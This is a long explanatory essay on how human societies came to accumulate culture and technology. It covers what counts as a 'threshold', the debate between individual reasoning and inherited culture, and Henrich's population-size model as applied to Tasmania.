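# How human societies became intelligent and technological, and what this implies for AI

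## The human record and what counts as a threshold

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. For most of that time people lived in small groups, foraged, and worked with stone, bone and wood. Farming, cities, metals and writing all appeared within roughly the last 12,000 years, or 4 per cent of the species' existence, and coal-powered factories within the last tenth of 1 per cent. Over the same 12,000 years the largest political unit grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion. *Human societal development* (Carmel, 2023) puts this increase at seven orders of magnitude.

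Archaeologists, anthropologists and economists disagree about why the change came so late and then happened so fast. They have proposed causes including accumulated culture, language, new sources of energy, food production, metallurgy, specialisation and capital, and they often describe one of these as the threshold humanity had to cross. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now borrow the argument to ask whether machines might cross a similar threshold. The disagreement is partly about facts, since several key dates are uncertain, and partly about the word "threshold", which people use for at least three different things.

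### A short timeline

| Event | Approximate date | How firm the date is |
|---|---|---|
| First stone tools | 3.3 million years ago | Disputed; the true start may be earlier or later |
| Larger brains | 2.0–1.8 million years ago | Onset uncertain; growth continued long afterwards |
| Controlled fire | By 780,000 years ago | Disputed; possible from 1.5 million years ago |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago | Disputed; depends on which features count |
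| Farming | 12,000–10,000 years ago | Broadly agreed; later in many regions |
| Smelting of metal | 7,000 years ago | Partly disputed; some chronologies start 2,000 years earlier |
| Writing | 5,300 years ago | Broadly agreed |
| Coal-powered industry | 250 years ago | Agreed, though the change was gradual |

The Cambridge archaeologist Alastair Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, starts the record of stone tools at Lomekwi 3, a Kenyan site about 3.3 million years old. Oldowan tools, which are simple flakes struck from a hand-held core, appear around 2.9 million years ago. Because finds are so sparse, Key also uses the ages of the known sites to estimate statistically when toolmaking began, and gets about 3.9 million years ago. But sharp flakes alone don't prove deliberate toolmaking, since they can also be made by accident. *Flake production* (Proffitt, de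 Sousa Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) found that capuchin monkeys in Brazil accidentally knock off sharp flakes when they crack nuts with stones, and that these flakes resemble those archaeologists attribute to early hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees).

Brains grew from some 500 cubic centimetres in the australopithecines, a group of early African hominins, to more than 1,000 in late *Homo erectus* and up to about 1,500 in later species (*A Brain for Speech*). The oldest known *Homo erectus* fossils are about 2 million years old (IFLScience, *Oldest Ever Homo Erectus Fossils Dating To 2 Million Years Old*, 2026). The dispute over fire is partly about what to count, since people probably gathered flames from wildfires before they could light their own (Nature Asia, *Early evidence for deliberate fire-making*, 2025).

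The date for *Homo sapiens* matters most to the puzzle, and it rests on fossils that *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco* (2017) dates to 315,000 years ago, plus or minus 34,000. The face, jaw and teeth look modern, but the braincase is more primitive. John Hawks, a palaeoanthropologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, objected in Scientific American that the discoverers had not compared the fossils with *Homo antecessor*, a species from Spain some 800,000 years old, so the modern-looking features might be old ones that this population had kept. Scerri, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa*, place Jebel Irhoud within *Homo sapiens* but find the full set of modern skull features only between about 100,000 and 40,000 years ago. A later date shortens the delay, but even on the latest of these dates, people with fully modern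 skulls foraged for nearly 30,000 years before anyone farmed.

Technology did change during this long period, but researchers disagree about when the pace picked up. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, counted the steps needed to make stone tools. ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology* gives their counts as two to four steps until 1.8 million years ago, at most seven over the next 1.2 million years, and 18 by about 600,000 years ago. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* instead describes innovations separated by very long periods without change, with new ones accumulating steadily only from about 100,000 years ago.

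### Basic terms

Culture is information, such as a recipe, that affects people's behaviour and that they acquire from others through teaching, imitation or other social learning. Social learning means learning from what others do or make. An apprentice learns socially by watching a toolmaker strike flint, but not by finding the right angle alone through trial and error.

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period. If *r* is the continuous growth rate, the quantity after time *t* is its starting value multiplied by e^(*rt*), and the doubling time is ln 2 / *r*, or about 0.69 / *r*. For low rates, the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. A population that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years, and one that grows by 0.1 per cent a year doubles in about 700 years.

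In a Malthusian economy, higher output leads to more people and leaves income per person near its old level. If a better plough lets a valley grow a tenth more grain, the valley ends up with about a tenth more inhabitants, who eat much as their grandparents did. Historians can therefore use population as a proxy for output. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) does this to estimate world output going back two million years. The method assumes that income per person hardly moved, so the resulting series is not independent evidence for that assumption. The link between population and output also weakened in the last century or so, when wealth began to grow faster than population.

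### Three meanings of "threshold"

In the first sense, a threshold is a necessary condition, a factor without which the later development could not have happened. When someone sets a pile of wood on fire with a match, the fire needs oxygen as well as the match, but the oxygen is already there, and only striking the match changes anything. In *Expanding the causal menu*, the philosophers Planer and Pain (2024) use this case to distinguish a potential difference-maker (the oxygen) from an actual one (striking the match). They call talk of "necessary conditions" in human evolution ambiguous, because it can mean only that a factor was a potential difference-maker, like the oxygen.

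A threshold can also be a critical value, the level a quantity must exceed for a process to sustain itself. For example, a craft spreads if each canoe-builder trains more than one successor on average, and eventually disappears if each trains fewer than one, even if the canoes are good. Hanson considers a similar idea for whole economies, that a faster kind of growth may be impossible below a certain size, density or level of technology, which would explain why it did not begin earlier.

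Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, looked for turning points of this kind in the Seshat database, which describes hundreds of past polities, from villages to empires. They condensed nine measures, including population, territory, writing and money, into two main axes. The first tracks overall complexity and accounts for 77 per cent of the variation. The second contrasts information tools, such as writing and money, with size, and accounts for 6 per cent. As polities became more complex, they at first mostly grew in size, then mostly improved their writing, texts and money, and then mostly grew again. Shin and colleagues call the first turn the Scale Threshold (Upper Egypt was near it around 3600 BC) and the second the Information Threshold. They suggest that polities had to be able to handle more information before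 they could grow beyond a certain size.

That is a reasonable hypothesis about a critical value, but the evidence for it is two bends in an average curve. The middle stretch is nearly universal in the sample's Old World regions but much less common in its six American ones. Shin and colleagues also warn that another pattern in the data, a clustering of polities into two groups, appears to be a statistical artefact.

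Economists tend to have a third meaning in mind, a lasting rise in the growth rate. Hanson describes world output as a sequence of exponential "growth modes", with hunting, farming and industry each having a far shorter doubling time than the mode before. In this sense, a factor is a threshold only if it moves the economy to a shorter doubling time and the economy stays there, so a one-time jump in output does not qualify.

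It is often hard to tell whether a rise lasted. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* uses the share of immature skeletons in cemeteries as a sign of population growth. It finds about 720 years of growth after farming arrived, then nearly 1,000 years of relative stability. The first seven centuries alone would look like a shift to a new growth rate. The whole period looks more like a move to a higher population level, which is what a Malthusian economy should produce, although the long-term trend is too weak to be statistically significant.

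Some of the apparent acceleration towards the present could come from coarse data alone. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers*, point out that archaeological growth rates for foragers are orders of magnitude below the rates that ethnographers observe in recent groups. They explain that archaeological data are too coarse to capture the real swings in population. A population that doubles in 70 years and halves in the next 70 shows no growth if the record has one point every 140 years.

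Brain size can be a threshold in the sense of a necessary condition without being one in the sense of a trigger. A large brain was plausibly necessary for farming and metallurgy; Planer and Pain doubt, for instance, that *Homo erectus* could have invented the bow and arrow. Yet brain size had been within today's range for nearly 290,000 years when farming began, which makes it more like a background condition than a trigger. Hanson's series also shows no lasting rise in growth around 300,000 years ago, but this is weak evidence, because the series has only two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC and could hardly have shown such a rise. The role of brain shape is less clear. It reached its present range only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, according to *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, so some change in cognition may have come much later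 than the change in size.

### Turning points in hindsight

People who live through a turning point may be unable to see it. Hanson notes that a new growth mode can exist in small amounts well before it affects total growth. Suppose a new sector makes up one thousandth of an economy and doubles every 15 years, while everything else doubles every 900 years (roughly Hanson's figures for industry and farming). After 50 years, the whole economy's growth rate has risen only from about 0.08 to 0.12 per cent a year, which nobody would notice without modern statistics. After another century, the new sector is about as large as everything else combined.

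Even in hindsight, the date of a threshold can depend on the method used to find it. When Hanson adds separate exponential curves together, industry becomes the largest term in 1903. When he lets the curves interact, so that old and new sectors can complement each other, the date moves to 2020. Both versions fit the data about equally well.

In hindsight, researchers can also see turning points that never happened. Archaeologists long believed that modern behaviour, including art, ornaments and complex tools, appeared suddenly in Europe around 50,000 years ago, and many attributed it to a genetic mutation. As Planer and Pain recount, later work in Africa found many of the same things dating from tens of thousands of years earlier. They appear in one region, disappear, and then return. A mutation that had spread through the whole population should have left steadier traces, and most specialists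 have dropped the idea of a sudden origin.

### Four tests for a proposed cause

Four questions help judge whether a factor was a threshold, and in which sense. Did the factor come before the change it is supposed to explain? Did societies without it stall? Did it arise independently several times? And does some mechanism link it to further growth?

The order of events is often the hardest thing to settle. Handaxes, which are large cutting tools flaked on both faces, appear about 1.76 million years ago. A small projection on a palm bone, which braces the hand against heavy loads, first appears in a *Homo erectus* fossil from 1.42 million years ago. Using handaxes may have favoured stronger hands, or stronger hands may have come first and made handaxes possible, in which case the older fossils are missing. Key treats this as a chicken-and-egg problem. Either answer could be right, because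 very few *Homo erectus* hand bones survive.

Testing whether societies stall without a factor requires societies that lacked it for a long time and had little contact with those that had it. The Americas before European contact are the best large-scale case. Some American societies grew large without writing, which is evidence that writing isn't strictly necessary for size, but not that it isn't useful. Such comparisons are few, and they often share their data. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* lists eight quantitative studies of social complexity, but six draw on the Seshat databank, so agreement among the eight is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

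Shin and colleagues note that farming villages arose separately in about a dozen regions after the climate steadied at the end of the last Ice Age. A lucky invention would be unlikely to occur a dozen times within several thousand years after failing to occur for nearly 290,000, so the repetition suggests some shared condition, and climate is an obvious candidate. A factor that arose once and then spread may have mattered just as much, but a single case gives little idea of how likely it was.

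We need a mechanism to tell whether one change caused another or merely happened around the same time. Key, building on earlier work, describes one for brain growth in which better foraging brought richer food, the richer food needed a smaller gut and freed energy for a larger brain, and the larger brain allowed still better foraging. A loop like this could turn a small early change into a large one. But plausible loops are easy to devise for the remote past, and Key labels several others in the same review as logical conjecture. Such loops deserve more weight when someone has measured one of their links. Zink and Lieberman did this by showing that preparing meat and plants with stone tools greatly reduces the chewing needed to eat them.

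## Individual brains and accumulated culture

A large brain uses a lot of energy and makes birth more dangerous, so natural selection should have kept human brains small unless they brought some benefit that outweighed these drawbacks. Researchers disagree about what the benefit was. Some think large brains let individuals work out for themselves how to find food and stay safe in almost any environment. Others think large brains mainly let people learn what earlier generations had worked out, and that nobody is clever enough to do much without that knowledge.

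If human success came mainly from individual reasoning, people with modern brains should have been able to invent better technology fairly quickly. The long delay before farming is less surprising if success came mainly from inherited knowledge, because that knowledge had to build up first.

### Reasoning or inheritance

*The cognitive niche* (Pinker, 2010) argues that reasoning lets humans overcome other organisms' defences much faster than those organisms can evolve new ones. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Animals normally overcome these defences by evolving better weapons or livers, which takes many generations. A human hunter can work out how the prey behaves and design a trap within a lifetime. Pinker doesn't credit reasoning alone, because he thinks know-how, language and cooperation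 between non-relatives each made the other two more valuable.

Pinker gives the example of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. They recognise an active burrow by the insects at its entrance, smoke out the armadillo with slow-burning material from termite nests, seal the other exits and listen at the ground for movement. On one hunt, after the hunters had dug several holes and missed the animal, a man knotted a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where to dig. Pinker credits their methods partly to tradition and partly to improvisation, but we can't tell from the description alone how much each contributed.

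Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue in *The cultural niche* (2011) that humans are smarter than other animals, but that no individual is nearly smart enough to work out how to live in even one habitat. The Central Inuit, for example, had only driftwood, horn and antler for making bows. They made short bows that curved backwards when unstrung, and lashed a web of sinew to the back, where the wood would otherwise fail under tension. Such a bow is a product of cumulative culture, in which people build on earlier improvements until the result exceeds what one individual could invent alone. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues introduced the term in 1993. They compared the process to a ratchet because people keep each improvement and add to it instead of slipping back.

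Supporters of the cognitive niche also give copying a role, since it lets many people use a discovery without each repeating the work. Boyd and colleagues reply that copying would leave a population no better off if all it did was save people that work. Suppose the right way to hunt yields 10 units of food, an outdated way yields nothing, and working out the right way uses up 3 units, leaving 7. While copiers are rare, they get nearly the full 10, so copying spreads. But people then increasingly copy other copiers, and as the environment changes, more of what they copy is out of date. Copying stops spreading once copied behaviour is right only 70 per cent of the time, because copiers then also average 7. Everyone then averages 7 units, the same as they would without copying.

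Copying therefore helps a population only if it also leads to better knowledge. Boyd and colleagues suggest several ways this could happen. People can work things out for themselves when that is easy and copy others when it is hard. They can start from a reasonably good bow and adjust it, which is far easier than designing one from scratch. They can also copy the most successful people, perhaps combining one hunter's bow shape with another's sinew binding, without knowing why either works.

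The two explanations therefore predict different things about users' understanding. If reasoning produced a technology, at least some of its users should know what each part is for. Boyd and colleagues report that Fijian women who share taboos on eating certain fish during pregnancy give quite different reasons for them, although the taboos do reduce poisoning. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root containing cyanide. People leach and toast it thoroughly. Even amounts of cyanide too small to taste can do serious harm over time.

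These cases show that useful practices can persist without much understanding, but people may still have understood something when the practices began. The West Greenland kayak keel seems to have come from a mixture of reasoning, copying and luck. In 1824 an Inuit hunter named Jens Reimer, who wanted to shoot from a kayak without it veering off course, fixed a plate to the stern in imitation of a ship's rudder. It worked badly. Younger hunters made cruder copies and hid them under the waterline out of embarrassment. These copies turned out to keep the kayak steady, and small improvements followed over the next fifty years.

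### Stranded explorers

Boyd and colleagues' most vivid evidence comes from European explorers stranded in places where local people lived well. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two well-equipped ships to look for the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped them at King William Island in Arctic Canada, and the whole crew died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. In *Culture*, Boyd puts the death toll at 129 and notes that the Central Inuit had fed their families in the region for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik Inuit how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

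The comparison is useful because the British, the Norwegians and the Netsilik all had the same kind of brain, but it is far from a controlled experiment. Franklin had well over a hundred men to feed in a place that normally supported small groups, while Amundsen had six companions. Lead from tinned food may also have weakened Franklin's men. And disasters are more likely to enter the history books than cases in which stranded people coped, so we can't use such stories to estimate how often people fail.

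Even at face value, Franklin's fate shows only that a human brain isn't enough by itself. The brain was still necessary, since a chimpanzee that spent two winters with the Netsilik would not have learned to sew a parka. The story also doesn't show how the ancestors of the Netsilik acquired their knowledge. They may have reasoned much of it out over the centuries, which would fit Pinker's explanation fairly well.

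The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better test, because they were living in their own country. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older, more knowledgeable people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group lost its kayaks, bows and leisters (three-pronged fish spears). People remembered these tools but could not make them again until migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced them around 1862. The Polar Inuit took them up immediately, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow. Capable people failed for about forty years to rebuild these tools, which is stronger evidence than Franklin's two winters, but this is one case and rests largely on travellers' reports.

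### Children, apes and monkeys

Experiments can better distinguish between these explanations. If humans just have more general intelligence, young children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of test. If humans evolved mainly to learn from others, children should be ahead on social tests first. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing a tool that works. The social tasks involved copying a solution, communicating, and working out what another person was looking at or trying to do.

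| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Choosing a tool that works | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning a solution by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' attention and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

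Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved specialised social skills, which children use to acquire everything else. The pattern of results counts against a uniform advantage in intelligence, but the size of the social gap depends heavily on one task. The social score is the average of three scales, and one of these, social learning, consists of a single task with three trials. Without that task, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social score falls from 38 percentage points to 20.

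There are also large differences in both directions within the physical average. Children did better on three of the four causality tasks, and chimpanzees did far better on the fourth, which involved using a stick. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans could be specialised for understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's intentions as a special case. That would bring their result closer to Pinker's view. The children had been talking for about a year, so culture had had some time to shape them. Herrmann and colleagues also note that domestic dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones. Dogs have no technology, so being good at social tasks is not sufficient for cumulative culture.

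Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tested groups instead of individuals. They built a three-stage puzzle box. The solver had to slide a door, then press a button to slide it further, then turn a dial to slide it further still. The rewards improved at each stage, from carrot to apple to grapes for the animals and from small to large stickers for the children.

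Of 33 chimpanzees in four groups, one reached the final stage of the puzzle box in 30 hours, and four others reached the second stage. No capuchin monkey reached the final stage in 53 hours. Among 35 children aged three and four, in eight groups, 15 reached it in two and a half hours. The children taught each other, usually with instructions such as which button to push, and made 215 spontaneous gifts of stickers. Dean and colleagues saw no teaching or voluntary gifts among the animals. Every child who reached the final stage had been taught, had received gifts, or had mostly copied others, but none of these applied to seven of the eight children who never got started. Dean and colleagues found no evidence for several rival explanations, including that dominant animals monopolize the box or that animals settle for the first solution they find.

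In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner questioned the comparison between the children and the animals. The animals worked for food and the children for stickers, and she wondered whether the children would have been as easy-going if the reward had been candy. She also thought that chimpanzees might need more time to invent a behaviour and more demonstrations to pass it on.

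A more serious problem is that Dean and colleagues never tested children alone. In *Skills and motivations underlying children’s cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), including Dean and Kendal from the earlier study, gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for at most 20 minutes each. Nine reached the final stage, compared with 15 in the groups, but the difference is not statistically significant. The groups had a clear advantage at the beginning, where 27 children solved at least one stage, compared with 16 working alone. Company may have helped mainly by encouraging children to try. The experiments therefore show that children support one another's learning much more than chimpanzees or capuchins do, but also that a child could invent the final solution alone.

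### A loop between knowledge and brains

If culture was the main benefit of a large brain, it may also have caused the brain to grow. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, call this the cultural brain hypothesis. In a group with useful knowledge, people who are good at learning it eat better and raise more children. Selection then favours larger brains, which can store more, and longer childhoods, which leave more time to learn. Later generations can hold more knowledge and add to it, which gives good learners a further advantage. On this account, the roughly 56 billion neurons that the human lineage added over about 2 million years were mainly for learning from others and teaching them. Eventually there was more knowledge than one brain could hold, and people divided it among themselves.

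Human lives seem adapted to slow learning. Pinker cites data showing that men in hunter-gatherer societies eat more than they produce until age 18 and their output peaks at 32. Hunting evidently takes many years to master. This fits both explanations, however, because a hunter could spend those years absorbing traditions or practising inference.

The loop doesn't start automatically. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues simulated it in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) and found that it takes off only under a narrow set of conditions:

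- **Copying must be accurate**, or improvements disappear before anyone can build on them.
- Ancestors must already be fairly good at learning for themselves, because otherwise there is little worth copying.
- The environment must be rich enough for extra knowledge to bring in the food that a larger brain needs.
- A few individuals must not do most of the reproducing.

This makes the takeoff a threshold in the sense of a critical value. A species can copy a good deal and still remain below it, which would help explain why social learning is common among animals but cumulative culture is rare. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* describes a model with a related limit, in which social learning reliably takes hold only when individuals know a moderate amount. When they know very little, their behaviour is too unreliable to be worth copying, and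 when they know a great deal, they hardly need to copy. Neither model establishes where the critical values lay for early humans.

The experiments with children are also harder to interpret if culture and the abilities that support it strengthen each other. *The origins of human cumulative culture* points out that other species have weaker forms of most abilities once considered uniquely human, such as teaching. It argues that the human versions became stronger because foragers already depended on shared knowledge. If so, the teaching and copying that Dean and colleagues observed are partly a result of cumulative culture, and comparing living species can't show which came first.

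### Is cumulative culture unique to humans?

Whether other animals have cumulative culture depends partly on how it is defined. Reindl and colleagues distinguish two definitions. The process-based definition requires only that a behaviour improves as individuals learn it from one another and modify it. The product-based definition also requires a result that no individual could invent alone. Some animals plausibly meet the first definition. Japanese macaques became more efficient at washing food over about 60 years, and pigeons that learn routes from one another gradually find more direct ones. But a single macaque or pigeon could perhaps have reached the same result.

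Two experiments from 2024 bear on the stronger standard. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges and colleagues gave bees a box containing sugar. To reach it, a bee had to push one tab aside, for no reward, and then move another. Bees left with the box for up to 24 days never opened it. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step, yet about a third of the untrained bees that watched a demonstrator learned both steps without that reward. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees in two groups a puzzle that none of them solved in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each group, 14 others learned the skill.

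These results undermine the claim that only humans can learn from others what they fail to discover alone. They also support Horner's point about time, since trained demonstrators had little effect on the chimpanzees in Dean and colleagues' study. But in both experiments humans designed the solution and taught it to the first animal, and neither the bees nor the chimpanzees improved it. The experiments therefore show that animals can learn a behaviour they could not invent themselves, which is only one part of accumulating culture.

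In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2025) propose that human culture differs from animal culture in being open-ended, meaning that it can keep generating new and increasingly diverse behaviour. Food-washing can improve only until the food is clean and the method is quick. People who learn to make cord, by contrast, can use it for nets, snares, bowstrings and sewing, and each use creates new problems to solve. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that open-endedness may depend on abilities such as setting new goals, combining parts in new ways and reasoning by analogy.

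This proposal fits the historical record better than the claim that only humans accumulate culture, because the record consists mostly of new kinds of activity. It is harder to test, since no experiment can run long enough to show that a process has no end. It also restores part of the case for individual reasoning. Pinker suggested that people take abilities that evolved for physical and social problems, extend them to abstract subjects by metaphor, and combine them. If analogy and new goals keep culture developing, the quality of individual minds still matters even once people copy each other accurately.

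### When it began

Paige and Perreault used their counts of toolmaking steps, such as preparing the edge of a stone before striking it, to date the beginning of cumulative culture. To find when tools became too complex for one person to invent, they used other primates' tools and stoneworking experiments to estimate how many steps toolmakers could manage without cumulative culture. Tools clearly required more steps than this only after about 600,000 years ago.

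Other evidence of cumulative culture points to roughly the same period. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) lists hearths, consistent use of fire, and structures made from logs cut with hafted tools (stone blades fixed to handles). *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* puts the earliest evidence between 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. It relies on experiments in which modern people learn to make ancient tools. These suggest that many of the later handaxes and hafted tools are too difficult to master alone or by simple observation. At Jaljulia in Israel, archaeologists found handaxes from which the makers had struck one large, planned flake. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* treats these as a sign of cumulative culture by the end of the Lower Palaeolithic, the earliest part of the Stone Age.

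The date is best read as the latest possible one, because most materials other than stone don't survive. An elaborate tradition of nets, poisons or wooden traps could have left no trace. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* (Stibbard-Hawkes, 2025) shows that even some recent hunter-gatherers, whose minds are certainly modern, would leave little evidence of complex technology or symbolic behaviour. There may also have been no single beginning. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes a series of changes in which more complex techniques and more structured ways of passing them on developed together.

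If Paige and Perreault are even roughly right, cumulative culture is about twice as old as *Homo sapiens*, and Neanderthals may have inherited it from an ancestor they shared with us. It also began nearly 590,000 years before farming. It can therefore be a necessary threshold, but its appearance alone doesn't explain why growth sped up when it did.

The date also raises a difficulty for the cultural brain hypothesis. Brains began to grow about 2 million years ago, some 1.4 million years before stone tools exceeded the baseline. Early humans may have had a rich culture in materials that rotted. Ordinary social learning, without much accumulation, may have been enough to favor larger brains. Richer food may also have started the growth, with culture driving it later. Herrmann and colleagues think the crucial social skills had probably not yet evolved in *Homo erectus* 1 to 2 million years ago,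 partly because its childhood brain growth was closer to a chimpanzee's. That makes a rich early culture the least likely of the three explanations.

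## Population size, contact and accurate copying

Cumulative culture began nearly 600,000 years before farming, so something must have kept it from growing faster. Too few people may have been in contact with one another. In a small, isolated group, learners have few experts to copy and rarely improve on what they copy. A skill can then decline over the generations even though people are as clever as their ancestors.

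*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) turned this idea into a mathematical model in which every skill needs a minimum number of learners. Some archaeologists have used population size to explain both gains and losses of technology, while others doubt that it explains either.

### How the model works

Suppose all the young people in a population learn to make fishing nets by copying the best netmaker of the previous generation. Most make worse nets than the expert because they miss a detail or misunderstand its purpose. A few make better ones, through luck or a successful experiment. The next generation then copies the best of these new netmakers.

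Average netmaking skill rises if the expert's lead over the average netmaker is larger than the gap between her and her average pupil. For example, if she is 7 points above her generation's average and her pupils average 5 points below her, the new average is 2 points higher. The expert's lead tends to be larger in a larger population, because the best of a thousand netmakers is usually better than the best of ten.

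Henrich assumes that the results of copying follow a Gumbel distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The change in average skill per generation is then

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where α is the most common shortfall, β is the spread of results and *N* is the number of learners. The expert's lead comes to β ln *N*. The average shortfall is α − 0.577β, a little less than the most common one, because a few learners do very well. Skill therefore accumulates only if *N* is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577).

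| With β = 1 | Easy skill (α = 5) | Hard skill (α = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Learners needed for improvement | About 83 | About 1,670 |
| Chance that a given learner surpasses the expert | About 1 in 150 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| Change per generation with 4,000 learners | +3.9 | +0.9 |
| Change per generation with 800 learners | +2.3 | −0.7 |

If the population falls from 4,000 learners to 800, it gradually loses the hard skill but still improves the easy one, though more slowly. Someone may still occasionally surpass the expert, but too rarely to make up for what the other learners lose. People can therefore reinvent a technique repeatedly and lose it each time.

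In this model, copying fidelity, meaning how accurately learners reproduce the skill or knowledge they copy, matters more than population size. Doubling the number of learners adds 0.69β to the change per generation, however large the population is. But if better teaching lowers α for the hard skill from 8 to 7, the number of learners needed falls from about 1,670 to about 620. More variation among learners also reduces the number needed. If their results are twice as spread out (β = 2), with α still at 8, 31 learners are enough, because the best of them will be much further ahead of the rest.

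### Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

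About 4,000 people lived on Tasmania at that time. Henrich estimates that about 800 of them were learners, assuming that only one sex practised any given skill and leaving out children and older people. Nobody knows how many people shared skills across the land bridge before the sea rose, so the starting figure of 4,000 learners in the example above is only an illustration.

Bone tools are the clearest loss. Tasmanians were making them at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, on the north coast, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in deposits from 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool in deposits from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappear, while stone tools become somewhat smaller and finer. Henrich's model predicts this mixture of loss and refinement if bone tools were harder to learn to make than stone tools.

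The evidence about fishing is more doubtful. Fish bones are common in deposits between 8,000 and 5,000 years old and absent after about 3,800 years ago, and European visitors reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. But the archaeologist Everett Bassett has suggested that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replies that the later deposits still contain seal bones but no fish bones. He adds that if Tasmanians never fished, their lack of fishing gear is just as puzzling. But it would be weaker evidence for the model, because isolation can't have made people lose a skill they never had.

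Several archaeologists have argued that Tasmanians gave up fishing or warm clothing because these weren't worth the effort in their climate. Henrich responds by comparing the Tasmanians with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, whose climate was colder and who hunted many of the same kinds of animals. The Fuegians had bows, fishing spears, seal nets and sewn bark canoes, and their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools to make. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with the South American mainland. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off tropical Australia, had little contact with anyone else, and their food-getting tools tied with the Tasmanians' as the simplest among 23 foraging groups. Climate alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the differences in technology, although these few societies also differed in other ways.

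The model also requires that Tasmanians learned from one another across the island. If each band had kept to itself, losing contact with Australia would have made little difference. Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, points out that hunting with dogs spread quickly across Tasmania after Europeans introduced it, and that stone from one quarry has been found 80 kilometres away. This is decent evidence that simple practices and materials travelled, but weaker evidence that difficult skills did, because those take longer to teach.

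### Objections to the model

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject both the model and its application to Tasmania. They argue that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians demonstrably stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Later Tasmanians still wove baskets, mined ochre and performed elaborate songs and dances, all of which must have been harder to learn. Vaesen and colleagues also credit the Tasmanians with seaworthy bark canoes, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women had to pull along by swimming.

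If they are right about bone points, Tasmanians lost an easy skill, whereas Henrich's explanation predicts the loss of difficult ones. He could reply that people probably used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, and that making the clothing may have been the difficult skill. But clothing rots, so its loss can only be inferred. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues responded to Vaesen and colleagues later in 2016, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, but left Tasmania for a separate paper, saying that little in the theory depended on this one case. Tasmanians did lose at least their bone tools, but it is much less clear that they lost complex skills.

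Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the best person, since children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. In their simulations, population size makes no difference if everyone copies a parent or follows the majority. If people copy at random, population size matters only within a certain range.

Henrich and colleagues reply that the studies Vaesen and colleagues cite describe two stages of learning. Children first learn from their parents, and later copy visibly more successful people. Aka foragers in Central Africa learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans.

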